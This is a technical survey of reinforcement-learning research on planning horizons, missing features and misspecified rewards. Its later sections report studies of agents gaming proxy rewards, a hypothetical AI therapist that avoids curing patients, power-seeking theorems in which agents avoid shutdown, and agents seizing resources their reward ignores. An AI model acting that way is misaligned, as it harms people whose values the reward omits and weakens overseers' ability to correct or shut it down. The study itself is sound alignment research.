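One action leads from the ordinary states to the fifth state of the next level. The agent works backward from the last level, so it passes the error of 0.02 to the ordinary states one level earlier and then doubles it again. After ten levels the error is about 10, although the true value is at most 1. The number of samples the agent needs grows by a factor of d/2, which is 4 here, with each level, so it would need on the order of a million samples for ten levels and a trillion for twenty.

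The problem in this example is a state missing from the agent's data, not a missing feature. The agent has to extrapolate to that state, and each level's extrapolation builds on the one below. Wang and colleagues identify two conditions that prevent this. One is that the recordings resemble what the policy would encounter. They measure the mismatch at each level with a number that is at least 1, and their limit on the squared error contains the product of these numbers. A mismatch of 1.1 at each of ten levels multiplies the limit by 2.6, while a mismatch of 2 multiplies it by 1,024.

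The other condition is that whenever the agent takes a weighted sum of the features as its estimate for one level and works back one step, the result is also a weighted sum of the features. Features that can represent only the true values may fail this condition, because the agent's intermediate estimates are not the true values.

An agent that can run new trials can also avoid this problem by learning from complete runs of the policy. Wang and colleagues point out that this approach needs only a polynomial number of samples, because it doesn't build each estimate on the next level's estimate. Complete returns helped with the worn machine in Case C for a similar reason.

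Du, Yang and Wang (2024), in *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation*, show even more clearly that the method of learning can determine the growth rate. They study problems where only a few of the many features matter and the features are wrong by at most a small amount, ε. The obvious approach, learning the last level first and then working backward, can double the error at each level, and they prove that no method can avoid the doubling unless it tries nearly every action. With ε = 0.001, an error that doubles at each of ten levels grows to about 1, which is as large as the problem's total reward.

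Their own algorithm keeps a separate list of candidate weights for each level. It tries the most promising candidates, checks whether their predictions match what happens next, and discards any that fail. Because it doesn't build one level's estimates on another's, the errors only add, and the loss is at most about 2εH, or 0.02 in the same example. The number of samples is polynomial as long as the number of features that matter is small and fixed.

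They also prove that this is close to the best possible. Reducing the loss to εH/T requires a number of samples that is exponential in T. So in this setting the loss has to grow roughly in proportion to the horizon, but it grows exponentially only because of the level-by-level method.

### Training on distant goals can create a blind spot

The results so far concern how a longer horizon changes the effect of errors in a given representation. A longer horizon in training can also change which information the agent uses. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies simulated robots that must reach a given goal, such as an arrangement of cubes. The robots learn from recordings made without any particular goal. The training procedure picks a moment in a recording and treats a later state from the same recording as the goal the robot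 was pursuing.

"Horizon" here means how far ahead the training procedure picks these goals. Zhou and colleagues varied it while keeping the test the same. In the test, a perfect planner broke each task into nearby subgoals, so the robot never had to aim for anything far away. Policies that copied the recorded actions became much worse at reaching nearby goals when trained on more distant ones. Policies trained by reinforcement learning declined less, and how much less depended on the training objective.

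This happens because a distant goal gives little information about what to do now. A robot can put three cubes in their places in six orders that all lead to the same final arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't determine which cube to pick up first. Zhou and colleagues prove that, given the current state, the information a future state carries about the present action can never increase with distance. It falls when different paths merge. Training on distant goals does little to make a policy use them, and Zhou and colleagues write that the policy may "overfit to spurious state features" instead.

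To check this, they measured how much a policy's action changes when the goal or the state changes slightly. Policies trained with longer horizons responded relatively more to the state and less to the goal, even when the goal was close. They then trained long-horizon policies to respond to the state the way a policy trained only on nearby goals does. In a task with three cubes, this raised the success rate from 4% to 30%. When the robot had to move one cube and ignore the other two, success rose from 18% to 74%, which suggests that the original policy had been reacting to cubes that didn't matter.

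The robot always received the goal as an input, so the goal isn't strictly an unseen feature. The policy had learned to ignore it, so better sensors would not have helped. Distance is only part of the cause. Some policies did well despite seeing distant goals, as long as their training included enough nearby ones, while replacing some of the goals with unrelated states made every method worse. The policies were harmed by training on goals that gave little information about the next action, as is often the case with distant goals.

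## When does an agent with an incomplete picture do better by looking less far ahead?

An agent judged over a hundred steps can sometimes score higher by planning only three steps ahead. The clearest case is an agent that has seen too little of the world to model it correctly. Researchers have since argued that a short planning horizon also suits agents that can't see part of their situation, but the evidence for that is weaker.

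### Planning with too little data

Jiang and colleagues study an agent that tries every action in every state n times, uses the results to estimate the chance of each next state, and then plans as if the estimates were exact. γ is again the planning discount, and the evaluation discount stays fixed.

The number of different policies that planning could produce depends on the discount factor γ. Suppose the rewards are known but the transition probabilities could be anything. With γ = 0, future rewards don't count, so unless there are ties, the only optimal policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. As γ rises, the set of policies that would be optimal under some transition probabilities never shrinks. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, it eventually includes at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

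The proof that the set never shrinks slows the world down. Suppose a policy is best in some world at γ = 0.5, and that world is changed so that at each step it stays in its current state with probability 8/9 and otherwise moves as before. Every policy is worth exactly five times as much to an agent with γ = 0.9 in the slowed world as to an agent with γ = 0.5 in the original. The ranking of policies is therefore the same, so any policy that can be best at 0.5 can also be best at 0.9.

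A larger set of policies makes it more likely that some poor policy looks good in the estimated model by luck. This is overfitting, which is also why a very flexible curve fitted to a few noisy points makes bad predictions.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the planning loss (the largest shortfall from the best policy over all starting states) is at most

(γ_eval − γ)R_max / ((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) + (2R_max / (1−γ)²) × √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

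Here γ_eval is the evaluation discount, R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be best at γ. The first term is the loss from short-sightedness. It equals R_max times the difference between the two effective horizons, so it is zero when the agent plans with the evaluation discount. The second term is the loss from scarce data, which grows with γ and shrinks as n rises.

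The table shows the results for 10 states, 2 actions, γ_eval = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 5%, with |Π| = 1,024, the number of all possible policies. Observation counts are for each action in each state.

| Planning γ | Cost of short-sightedness | Limit on the loss with 10,000 observations | Limit on the loss with 1,000,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
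| 0.9 | 90 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 180 | 63 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 522 | 52 |

With 10,000 observations, the limit is lowest at γ = 0.9, and with a million it is lowest at γ = 0.99. But no policy can lose more than 100 points here, so most of these limits are nearly or completely uninformative. The number of policies also affects the formula less than the explanation suggests. Going from 1 policy to 1,024 raises the part of the limit due to scarce data by about 43%, while going from γ = 0 to 0.99 multiplies the factor 1/(1−γ)² by 10,000.

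The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, where each action could lead to five of the ten states. The agent learned both rewards and transitions from 5, 10, 20 or 50 recordings of ten random actions each. It then planned with eleven values of γ from 0 to 0.99, and the researchers evaluated every policy in the true problem with γ = 0.99. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, on average and within almost every individual problem. Even with 50 recordings, the average best γ stayed below about 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps.

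Random problems probably favor short horizons. When each action can send the agent to any of half the states, the agent soon ends up in much the same mix of states whatever it did, so planning far ahead helps little. A short horizon would do worse on a problem with one large, delayed reward.

The best planning discount varied with the amount of data. Jiang and colleagues found that an agent could choose a good one by planning with part of the data and checking the policy against the rest (cross-validation). But they warn that a model built from a small validation set can make a myopic policy look better than it is.

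### Searching too deep in an imperfect model

A planner can also have too little information because it can't examine enough possible futures. Jiang and colleagues gave a tree-search planner an accurate model of RockSample, a standard test problem, and let it simulate 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures before acting. An intermediate search depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

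*HaM-World* (2026) reports a similar pattern for simulated robots controlled with a learned model. The planner uses the model to predict the outcomes of many action sequences, carries out the first action of the best one it finds, observes the result and plans again. The researchers trained the system with six-step plans, then varied the plan length without retraining it.

| Task | Return with 6-step plans | Best return (plan length) | Return with 20-step plans | Error of the model's forecast at step 20 |
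|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 63.6 (12) | 61.7 | 7.3 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 196.2 (14) | 168.1 | 9.5 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6) | 36.0 | 11.6 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 150.6 (6) | 126.0 | 14.1 |

Longer plans use the model's forecasts as inputs for further forecasts, so errors build up. Cartpole had the smallest error at step 20 and was the only task where 20-step plans beat 6-step plans. But forecast error can't be the whole explanation, because Reacher had the largest error and lost only 16% of its return, while Finger lost 86%. The test also favored short plans because the system had gathered its training data with six-step plans, and because the planner had to search a much larger space with the same number of candidate sequences when plans got longer.

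Even with these short plans, the planner counted later rewards, because it added a learned estimate of all the reward expected after the last simulated step. Its discount factor was 0.99 throughout. Changing the plan's length only changed how much of the future the planner simulated step by step and how much the estimate covered. The result supports limiting simulation in an unreliable model, but it isn't evidence for giving later rewards less weight.

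### Inferring a reward from few demonstrations

Scarce data can also leave gaps in the reward. For agents that infer a reward from an expert's behavior, *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a bound with the same two terms. Here the agent knows the transition probabilities but is uncertain about the reward, so the policies to count are those that would be best under some reward. A longer horizon again allows more of these policies, which gives the agent more ways to explain the few expert actions it has seen.

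The experiments used four kinds of grid world, two of which had rewards only at a few goal squares. The expert planned with a discount of γ = 0.99. The researchers counted the states in which the agent's action differed from the expert's, and the discount that gave the fewest differences was below 0.99 at every amount of data.

The best discount started high, then fell sharply and rose gently as the data increased, whereas in the random problems it had only risen. According to the researchers, an agent with almost no demonstrations needs to look far ahead to guess what the expert would do in unvisited states. With somewhat more data, overfitting becomes the main problem, and with even more, overfitting fades.

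Counting differences doesn't measure damage, because a wrong turn in an empty corridor counts the same as one at the edge of a cliff. The gap in these experiments also differs from a designer's omission, because the expert's actions reflect what the expert cares about and more demonstrations can therefore fill the gap. More demonstrations could not add a term for the condition of the rug to a reward formula that lacked one.

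### When looking further stops changing the policy

*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) extends the argument for short horizons to agents that can't see the full state. It uses the Blackwell discount factor, the value of γ above which the best policy no longer changes. For the machine in Case B, this is 0.63, because an agent with a higher γ always chooses Careful. For the workshop that the neighbors shut down after twenty steps, it is about 0.96. Work is also the best choice below 0.80, but the Blackwell discount factor marks only the last change in the best policy.

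*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* proves that such a value exists whenever there are finitely many states and actions, though it can be very close to 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to language models that earn a reward for a correct answer, where discounting encourages shorter reasoning. If γ is close enough to 1, the best policy is the one with the shortest reasoning among those with the highest success rate, but a lower γ can favor a shorter policy that succeeds less often. For example, if 10 tokens of reasoning succeed 80% of the time and 100 tokens succeed 90% of the time, the longer reasoning is worth more only if γ is above 0.9987, an effective horizon of about 765 tokens.

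Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and 2 actions, then merged states so that the agent could distinguish only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 of them. They estimated each version's Blackwell discount factor by lowering γ from 1 in steps of 0.01 until the best policy changed. The factor tended to fall as they merged more states, and with a single observation it was 0, so a myopic agent did as well as any other.

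Merging has this effect because it averages out differences between states. Suppose four states are worth 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. If the agent can't tell the 2 from the 8 or the 4 from the 6, the two situations it can distinguish are each worth 5 on average, so it has no reason to plan a route from one to the other. Lefebvre and Durand also prove that merging can't increase the agent's apparent influence over where it goes next. They conclude that practitioners should take short planning horizons more seriously, since most real problems are partly hidden from the agent.

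### Gaining little from foresight and losing little from blindness

An agent with poor vision gains little by looking further ahead if its Blackwell discount factor is low, but its poor vision doesn't necessarily do less harm. The planner in Case C, whose model left out wear, chose Fast at every γ, so the Blackwell discount factor in its model is 0. Yet when γ was 0.99, it did 144 points worse than an otherwise identical planner whose model included wear.

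Lefebvre and Durand compare only policies that are available to the agent with merged states. Measuring the harm done by merging would require comparing that agent with an otherwise identical one that sees every state. If a longer horizon helps the agent that sees every state a lot but leaves the other's result unchanged, the harm done by merging rises with the horizon.

The value of 0 for a single observation also follows from how the researchers built the merged problems. They assume that every hidden state behind an observation is equally likely, whatever the agent has been doing. This assumption gives the wrong answer for our machine, which can be new, used for one fast step, used for two, or worn out. If all four conditions are equally likely, Fast yields 1.5 on average and Careful yields 1.125. The merged model has only one state, so neither speed seems to affect what comes next, and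 Fast is best at every γ. But running the real machine fast makes it far more likely to be worn out. If a blind agent must keep to one speed, Careful is still better whenever γ is above 0.63. Some of the fall in the random problems may therefore come from the averaging in the merged model, which hides the long-term effects of the agent's choices.

Their second experiment avoids this problem by training agents directly in CartPole, a simulated environment where an agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole. The agent earns a point for every step the pole stays up, to a maximum of 500. Lefebvre and Durand added no noise, a little or a lot to the agent's readings of position, speed and angle. They trained ten agents for each combination of noise level and discount factor (0, 0.24, 0.49, 0.73 or 0.98), and tested all 150 on 100 new starting conditions.

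With clean readings, the largest discount factor gave the best results. With a little noise, a shorter horizon could do better than the longest one, and with a lot of noise no agent learned the task. The result with a little noise is direct evidence that a less accurate view of the state can favor a shorter horizon, measured by total reward on the real task. The test doesn't establish why, because noise hides the state but also makes it harder to learn from a given amount of practice, which is the problem of scarce data again. The experiment also can't support ignoring future rewards entirely, because each step earned one point whatever the agent did, so agents with γ = 0 had nothing to learn from.

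### Why more data doesn't fix an omission

An agent that overfits should look further ahead as its data improve, but more data of the same kind doesn't justify a longer horizon for an agent that is missing a feature. In Case C, the planner needs longer recordings, because Careful scores higher than Fast only when the record of rewards covers at least five steps. With three-step recordings, Fast would score higher whether the planner had ten or ten million of them. Cross-validation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the held-out recordings also end before the machine breaks.

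Jiang and colleagues say their result concerns estimation errors, and they credit Petrik and Scherrer with showing earlier that a short horizon can also reduce the loss from approximation errors in a model. Their formula is consistent with this. If we replace its term for loss from scarce data with the upper limit on loss from discarded information, the total can again be smallest at a moderate horizon, and more data wouldn't change that horizon. But because the total is a sum of upper limits, it shows only that a shorter horizon might help.

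Whether a shorter horizon helps depends on which feature is missing. Suppose the ground at the bigger workshop's site in Case A is too soft to build on, and the planner's model doesn't include the ground. The model predicts that the workshop will open after three steps, so the agent builds if γ is above 0.794. The workshop never opens and the agent earns nothing, while an agent with a lower γ keeps working and earns 100. A shorter horizon prevents all the harm here because the near-term rewards happen to favor the better choice, whereas in Case C they favored the worse one and no horizon helped.

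### When missing information calls for a longer horizon

The agents in the merged problems could use only their latest observation. Many real agents can look around to find out what they are missing, but the drawbacks come before the benefits.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information about the hidden state with one that plans only for reward. In two of the three tasks, diagnosis and Bandit, the agents needed several observations to tell the hidden possibilities apart. With a discount factor of 0.9, both agents behaved identically in these tasks, making about six observations in diagnosis and two in Bandit. With a discount factor of 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate was 7 percentage points higher in diagnosis and 22 points higher in Bandit. In the third task, Tiger, both agents succeeded at least 99%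 of the time at every discount factor tested. The results show that an agent may need a long horizon to benefit from gathering information, but they don't measure how much either agent lost by being short-sighted, because they compare two kinds of agent.

A short horizon in training can also make an unseen feature more harmful. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (Gözel, 2026) analyzes an agent that observes and controls one quantity, which a hidden quantity keeps pushing off course. The best policy that uses only the current observation does 10.4% worse than the ideal controller because it can't see the hidden quantity. A standard learning method settles on a policy that does 35% worse than that best policy, even though the agent could represent the better policy exactly.

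The method scores each action by adding one step of actual cost to its own estimate of the costs that follow. Because the hidden quantity keeps disturbing the visible one, deviations persist, and the method treats this persistence as an effect of the deviations themselves. It overestimates by a factor of fifteen how steeply costs rise with the size of a deviation, so it learns to correct much too strongly. Gözel started six simulated learners at the best policy, and all six moved away from it.

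Looking more steps ahead before relying on its own estimate removes the method's problem. The standard version looks only one step ahead, the shortest lookahead possible. The lookahead is part of the training procedure, and lengthening it doesn't require a higher discount factor. A longer lookahead works for much the same reason that complete returns showed which speed was better for the machine in Case C. Giving the agent a memory of past observations made no difference in the experiments.

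### How much a cutoff can cost

The loss from short-sightedness can be arbitrarily large. Nidadala and Guthi (2026), in *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that chooses at each of a fixed number of steps between a greedy action worth 1 point and a patient one worth nothing. If it ever takes the greedy action, it receives a penalty at the end. Suppose there are ten steps and the penalty is 1,000 points. An agent trained on only the first ten rewards takes the greedy action every time and ends with −990 points, while the patient policy ends with 0. A larger penalty would increase the loss but not change the agent's behavior, because the penalty is not among the rewards it was trained on.

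Discounting is less extreme than a cutoff, since it gives every later reward some weight. If the penalty arrives at the eleventh step, a penalty of 1,000 would not change the choice of an agent with γ = 0.5, but one above 2,046 would. This is consistent with the bound that Jiang and colleagues prove, in which the loss from short-sightedness is proportional to the largest possible reward. Their random problems had average rewards between 0 and 1, which kept that loss small. If rare disasters are possible, the same reduction in horizon could cause a far larger loss.

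Nidadala and Guthi also combine a cutoff with state aliasing. An agent chooses left or right at the start and then follows one of two long corridors, only one of which ends in a reward. The agent's features are the same in both corridors until the last state. If it learns from short clips that leave out both the first choice and the last state, the clips from the two corridors are identical, and the agent can't learn which way to go, however much data it has. This is an extreme case because the clips leave out the choice, but the agent fails to see the difference between the corridors only because the clips are too short.

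They don't reject short horizons, which other researchers have found useful for training on large problems. A short horizon is safe, for example, if ranking policies by their early rewards gives the same order as ranking them by their total rewards. An agent trained only on the early rewards can't check whether the two orders match, so someone else has to know about the later rewards.

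## What does a far-sighted agent do when its reward leaves something out?

An agent with an accurate model and plenty of data can still do harm if its reward leaves out something people value. In Case A, a longer planning horizon caused that kind of harm, because only a patient agent would invest in the polluting workshop. But the best-known mathematical model of incomplete rewards describes what happens as an agent keeps optimizing, and doesn't involve planning ahead.

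### Trading away what the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose proxy reward includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of every attribute, but the attributes depend on a limited resource, such as money or attention, so they can't all be high at once. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

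The paper's example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

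Suppose the system starts with 2 points each of revenue and quality and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being, for a true utility of 17.6. The robot raises revenue and quality at the expense of the other two. True utility rises at first, peaking at 20 when all four attributes reach 5 points. But the proxy is then 10, and the robot can still raise it. If no attribute can fall below zero, the robot finishes with about 7.1 points each of revenue and quality and none of diversity or well-being. The proxy has risen from 4 to 14.1, while true utility has fallen to 14.1, below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that utility eventually fell below its starting value whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

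The proof that this happens to every omitted attribute is short. If the robot settled on a final state in which well-being was still above its minimum, it could reduce well-being a little and use the freed attention to raise revenue. That would increase the proxy, so the robot would not have settled there. Any final state it settles in must therefore have every omitted attribute at its minimum.

How much harm this does depends on how much utility each trade gains and loses. Suppose there are only two attributes, revenue and well-being, which can add up to at most 10, and utility is their sum. The robot could trade 1,000 points of well-being for 1,000 points of revenue, and utility would still be 10. The loss becomes unlimited if each extra point of revenue adds less utility than the one before, while each lost point of well-being removes at least as much as the one before. Past some point,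 every trade then lowers utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the exact condition under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. For every level of utility, the set of possible states that are at least that good must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. When this condition doesn't hold, the guarantee no longer covers some incomplete proxies.

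They also show that people can get steady improvements from an incomplete proxy by changing it as the world changes. At each stage, the proxy should name the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use. At the start of the recommender example, spending a little more of the shared budget on revenue or quality is worth over three times as much as spending it on diversity or well-being, so the designers' proxy is a good one. Once all four attributes reach 5 points, extra budget is worth the same on any of them, and the designers should switch the robot off. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, wastes nothing in its trades, and doesn't prevent people from changing its goal.

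The model describes the state of the world as a function of time, where time is how long the robot has been optimizing, not how far ahead it looks. The model has no discount factor. In the recommender example, each small trade raises the proxy immediately, so a robot with γ = 0 would make the same trades and finish in the same state as a far-sighted one. A longer horizon would matter only if some trades required a temporary sacrifice, like the one needed to build the bigger workshop.

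### Optimizing harder and looking further ahead

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) varied the amount of optimization and the discount factor separately. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target.

They measure the amount of optimization with "optimization pressure", which runs from 0, where the agent acts at random, to 1, where it always takes the best action for its proxy reward. In one of their two versions, the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's discounted long-run value and α sets the amount of randomness. The pressure is e^(−α). If two actions are worth 3 and 2, an agent with α = 1 (a pressure of 0.37) picks the better one 73% of the time, and an agent with α = 0.1 (a pressure of 0.90) almost always does. The pressure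 can change while the discount factor stays the same.

Karwowski and colleagues collected 30,400 results from grid worlds, trees and randomly generated problems. For each problem they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed in different amounts of the other to make proxies. The proxies were therefore wrong in many places at once, rather than missing a particular feature. In 19.3% of the results, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased.

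Their explanation is geometric. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are the discounted frequencies with which it takes each action in each state. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward corresponds to a direction. As an agent improves its proxy reward, its point moves in the proxy's direction. While the point is inside the solid, the true reward rises too if the two rewards' directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Once the point reaches a face, it can only slide along it, and the true reward may fall.

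To isolate the effect of the horizon, they also varied only γ in a test on random problems. True reward fell more at higher values of γ, but the effect was tiny. On a scale where the worst policy scores 0% and the best scores 100%, the average fall on their fitted line was 0.3 percentage points when γ was near 0 and 1.0 point when γ was near 1. Differences in γ explained less than 1% of the variation, compared with 8% for the distance between the proxy and the true reward.

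This test probably understates the effect of planning further ahead, because it used the same γ for training and evaluation, and because long plans help little in random problems like these. It is weak evidence about environments where the agent can build things.

Karwowski and colleagues propose limiting the amount of optimization instead of the horizon. If the designer knows the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, training can stop as soon as continuing might reduce the true reward. This rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments, but stopping early lost an average of between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment.

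### Rewarding a means to an end

A longer horizon has a far larger effect in an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025). The proxy in that example rewards something that is useful only as a step toward a goal. Strictly speaking, the proxy contains an extra reward, but it leaves out the fact that the step has no value of its own.

The example has three states, and the agent can stay or move. M is a large number and ε is a small probability. Marklund and colleagues use the proxy values shown to illustrate the problem.

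| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Where the agent goes if it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | To the means with probability ε, otherwise nowhere |
| Means | −1 | M/20 | To the end |
| End | M | M | Back to the common state |

The agent can stay in the common state or at the means indefinitely, but it can't stay at the end. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves earns an average true reward of about 9.8 per step. An agent that stays at the means earns −1 per step, the worst possible result. But the proxy reward is 50 per step for staying at the means and averages about 10.3 for always moving, so an agent that maximizes its average proxy reward stays at the means forever.

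Marklund and colleagues consider only the long-run average, which corresponds to γ approaching 1. We can extend their example to a discounted agent that has just reached the means. Whether it stays or moves, it receives M/20 now. If it stays, it also receives M/20 at every later step, worth γM/(20(1−γ)) in total. If it moves, it receives M at the next step, worth γM, and then returns to the common state. When ε is very small, the agent will probably remain in that state for so long that later rewards add almost nothing. Staying is therefore worth more only when 1/(1−γ) is greater than 20, which means γ is above 0.95.

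So an agent with an effective horizon of less than 20 steps goes on to the end, as people want, and an agent with a longer one gets stuck. The threshold is the ratio of the two rewards. If the means gave a reward of M/100, only agents with an effective horizon above 100 steps would get stuck. The further ahead an agent looks, the smaller the error in its reward has to be for it to avoid getting stuck.

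If the agent can leave the common state faster, moving on becomes more attractive and the threshold rises. For a means that yields M/20, the threshold is (20 − 19ε)/(1 − 19ε) steps.

| Chance per step of leaving the common state (ε) | Effective horizon above which the agent stays at the means |
|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 24 |
| 0.02 | 32 |
| 0.04 | 80 |
| 0.05 | 381 |
| 1/19 or more | No horizon is long enough |

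A diagram in the paper uses ε = 1/15, which is above 1/19. With that value, a means with a reward of M/20 would not trap an agent at any horizon. The reward would have to be more than M/16. Marklund and colleagues give the M/20 illustration only for small ε, so the diagram doesn't contradict it, but the two can't describe the same case.

Unlike the patient investor in Case A, this agent gives up one large reward to keep collecting small ones.

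Proxies like this can arise when a system learns its reward from people's choices. Someone who compares two short clips of an agent's behavior will often prefer the clip that leaves the agent in a better position, but a common learning method assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and clips of a single move, the reward this method learns for each state equals that state's long-run value plus a constant. They also prove that a much smaller error is enough to trap an agent that maximizes average reward. A proxy made of 90% true reward and 10% long-run value does so whenever M is above 900 and ε is below 1/30.

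They point to an earlier experiment by Ibarz and colleagues in which an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a learned reward. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to fetching a key, but it was rewarded for reaching the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. This fits the example well, since the top rung is easy to revisit and completing the level ends the game. However, the experiment didn't vary γ, so it doesn't test the 20-step threshold.

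Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The therapist earns a small reward whenever a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, and a cured patient stops coming. If a cure were worth 20 of these small rewards to the therapist, and it could earn one per session, then by the calculation above a therapist with an effective horizon of more than 20 sessions would do better by never curing anyone. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the company would probably notice and change the reward, but they expect that another means might then cause the same problem.

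### Keeping options open

The therapist avoids a cure because it would end the supply of rewards. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study a broader tendency to avoid outcomes that close off other possibilities. They define an agent's power in a state s as

((1−γ)/γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V(s) is the highest discounted total the agent can get starting from s, and the average is over many possible rewards. The factor in front keeps power from growing merely because γ is close to 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state from which it can either stay put or move for good to one other place has a power of 2/3, which is the average of the higher of two random numbers.

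Turner and colleagues then shuffle the rewards among the states and ask which actions are best under most of the arrangements. Suppose an agent has to settle permanently in one of four rooms, one on the left and three on the right. The rooms give 1, 2, 3 and 4 points per step, in some order. There are 24 possible orders, and the best room is on the right in 18 of them, so an agent that chooses based only on where it will end up will usually go right.

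For every γ, they prove that if the right-hand side contains an exact copy of everything on the left, then going right is best under at least as many of the shuffled rewards as going left. If the right also contains something extra that could be worth choosing, then for γ strictly between 0 and 1, right is best more often than left for at least one set of rewards. Exact copies are uncommon, but another of their results covers many more environments, though only for agents that maximize average reward. These agents tend to avoid any single state they can't leave. Shutdown is often such a state, so under most rewards these agents do better by avoiding it. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, dying leads to one final screen, whereas staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes available.

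These theorems give the direction of the tendency but not how much it grows with the horizon, which a simple case can illustrate. An agent can go left, straight into a single room, or right, along a corridor of ten squares that leads to 99 rooms. Every room and square has a random reward between 0 and 1. The chance that going right is best is then 1/2 + 0.49γ¹⁰. It is 50% for an agent with γ = 0, which compares only the room on the left with the first square of the corridor. As γ increases, the distant rooms count for more, and the chance rises to 67% at γ = 0.9, 94% at γ = 0.99, and 99% as γ approaches 1.

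Having more power isn't always best, though. Turner and colleagues construct an environment where one action leads to more power than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is best under only a third of the possible rewards. Their theorems also assume that the agent sees everything and acts optimally. A 2022 sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extends the theorems to agents that don't act optimally, including some that learn from experience.

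Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that showing an agent will keep its options open and avoid shutdown is much weaker than showing it will seize control from people. He also argues that counting shuffled rewards doesn't predict what will happen when designers choose a reward carefully. Turner and colleagues had raised the same point, but added that it may be hard to find a reward without the bad incentives. Thorstad's objection seems right about the theorems, which establish that many goals give a far-sighted agent a reason to preserve its options. Whether this does harm depends on what the agent has to use up to preserve them.

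### When the agent takes what its reward ignores

Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources directly. It divides the world into regions, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. The agent is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its utility, so that whole region is an unrewarded feature.

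They prove that an agent loses nothing by gathering resources in such a region if it can do so with spare resources and get back everything it uses. It gains if the new resources are useful elsewhere. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI's) announcement of this work, says the resources have to be worth more than what the agent uses to extract them.

The horizon affects whether that condition holds. Benson-Tilsen and Soares score only the final state of the world, so delay doesn't count against their agent's investments. They give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to make and produce energy later. Suppose panels take 10 units of energy to make now and produce 1 unit at every later step. The agent's reward is energy, and the only place for the panels is a meadow that people enjoy. Building them is worth γ/(1−γ) − 10, which is positive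 only when the effective horizon is above 11 steps. An agent with a shorter horizon leaves the meadow alone. Tampering with a sensor, as an agent does in one gridworld experiment, can also mean giving up reward now to get more later.

The result changes if the agent needs the meadow. Suppose bees from the meadow pollinate an orchard, and without them the agent loses 3 units per step from the fortieth step onward. Covering the meadow then benefits the agent only if its effective horizon is between about 12 and 24 steps. An agent that looks further ahead preserves the meadow, much as a far-sighted agent looked after the machine in Case B. But it has no reason to preserve anything the bees don't need, such as a footpath or a rare orchid.

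An agent's tendency to keep its options open protects something its reward omits only if an option it is rewarded for depends on that thing. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase in a room, because nobody can undo the break. Their argument counts the reward functions made by shuffling rewards among states, most of which assign the room a different value when the vase is broken. But a reward that omits the vase assigns the room the same value either way, so the agent loses nothing by breaking the vase and will knock it over if walking around it takes an extra step.

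People can also be useful to an agent, as suppliers or partners. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent trades and cooperates as long as it gains more that way than by taking the resources. A longer horizon gives more weight to the gains from future trade, but also to the future uses of anything the agent could take, so it could favor either choice. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that a region isn't necessarily safe even if the agent's utility depends on it, because the agent may be able to use the region's resources to produce more utility elsewhere.

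### When the objective ignores what the model knows

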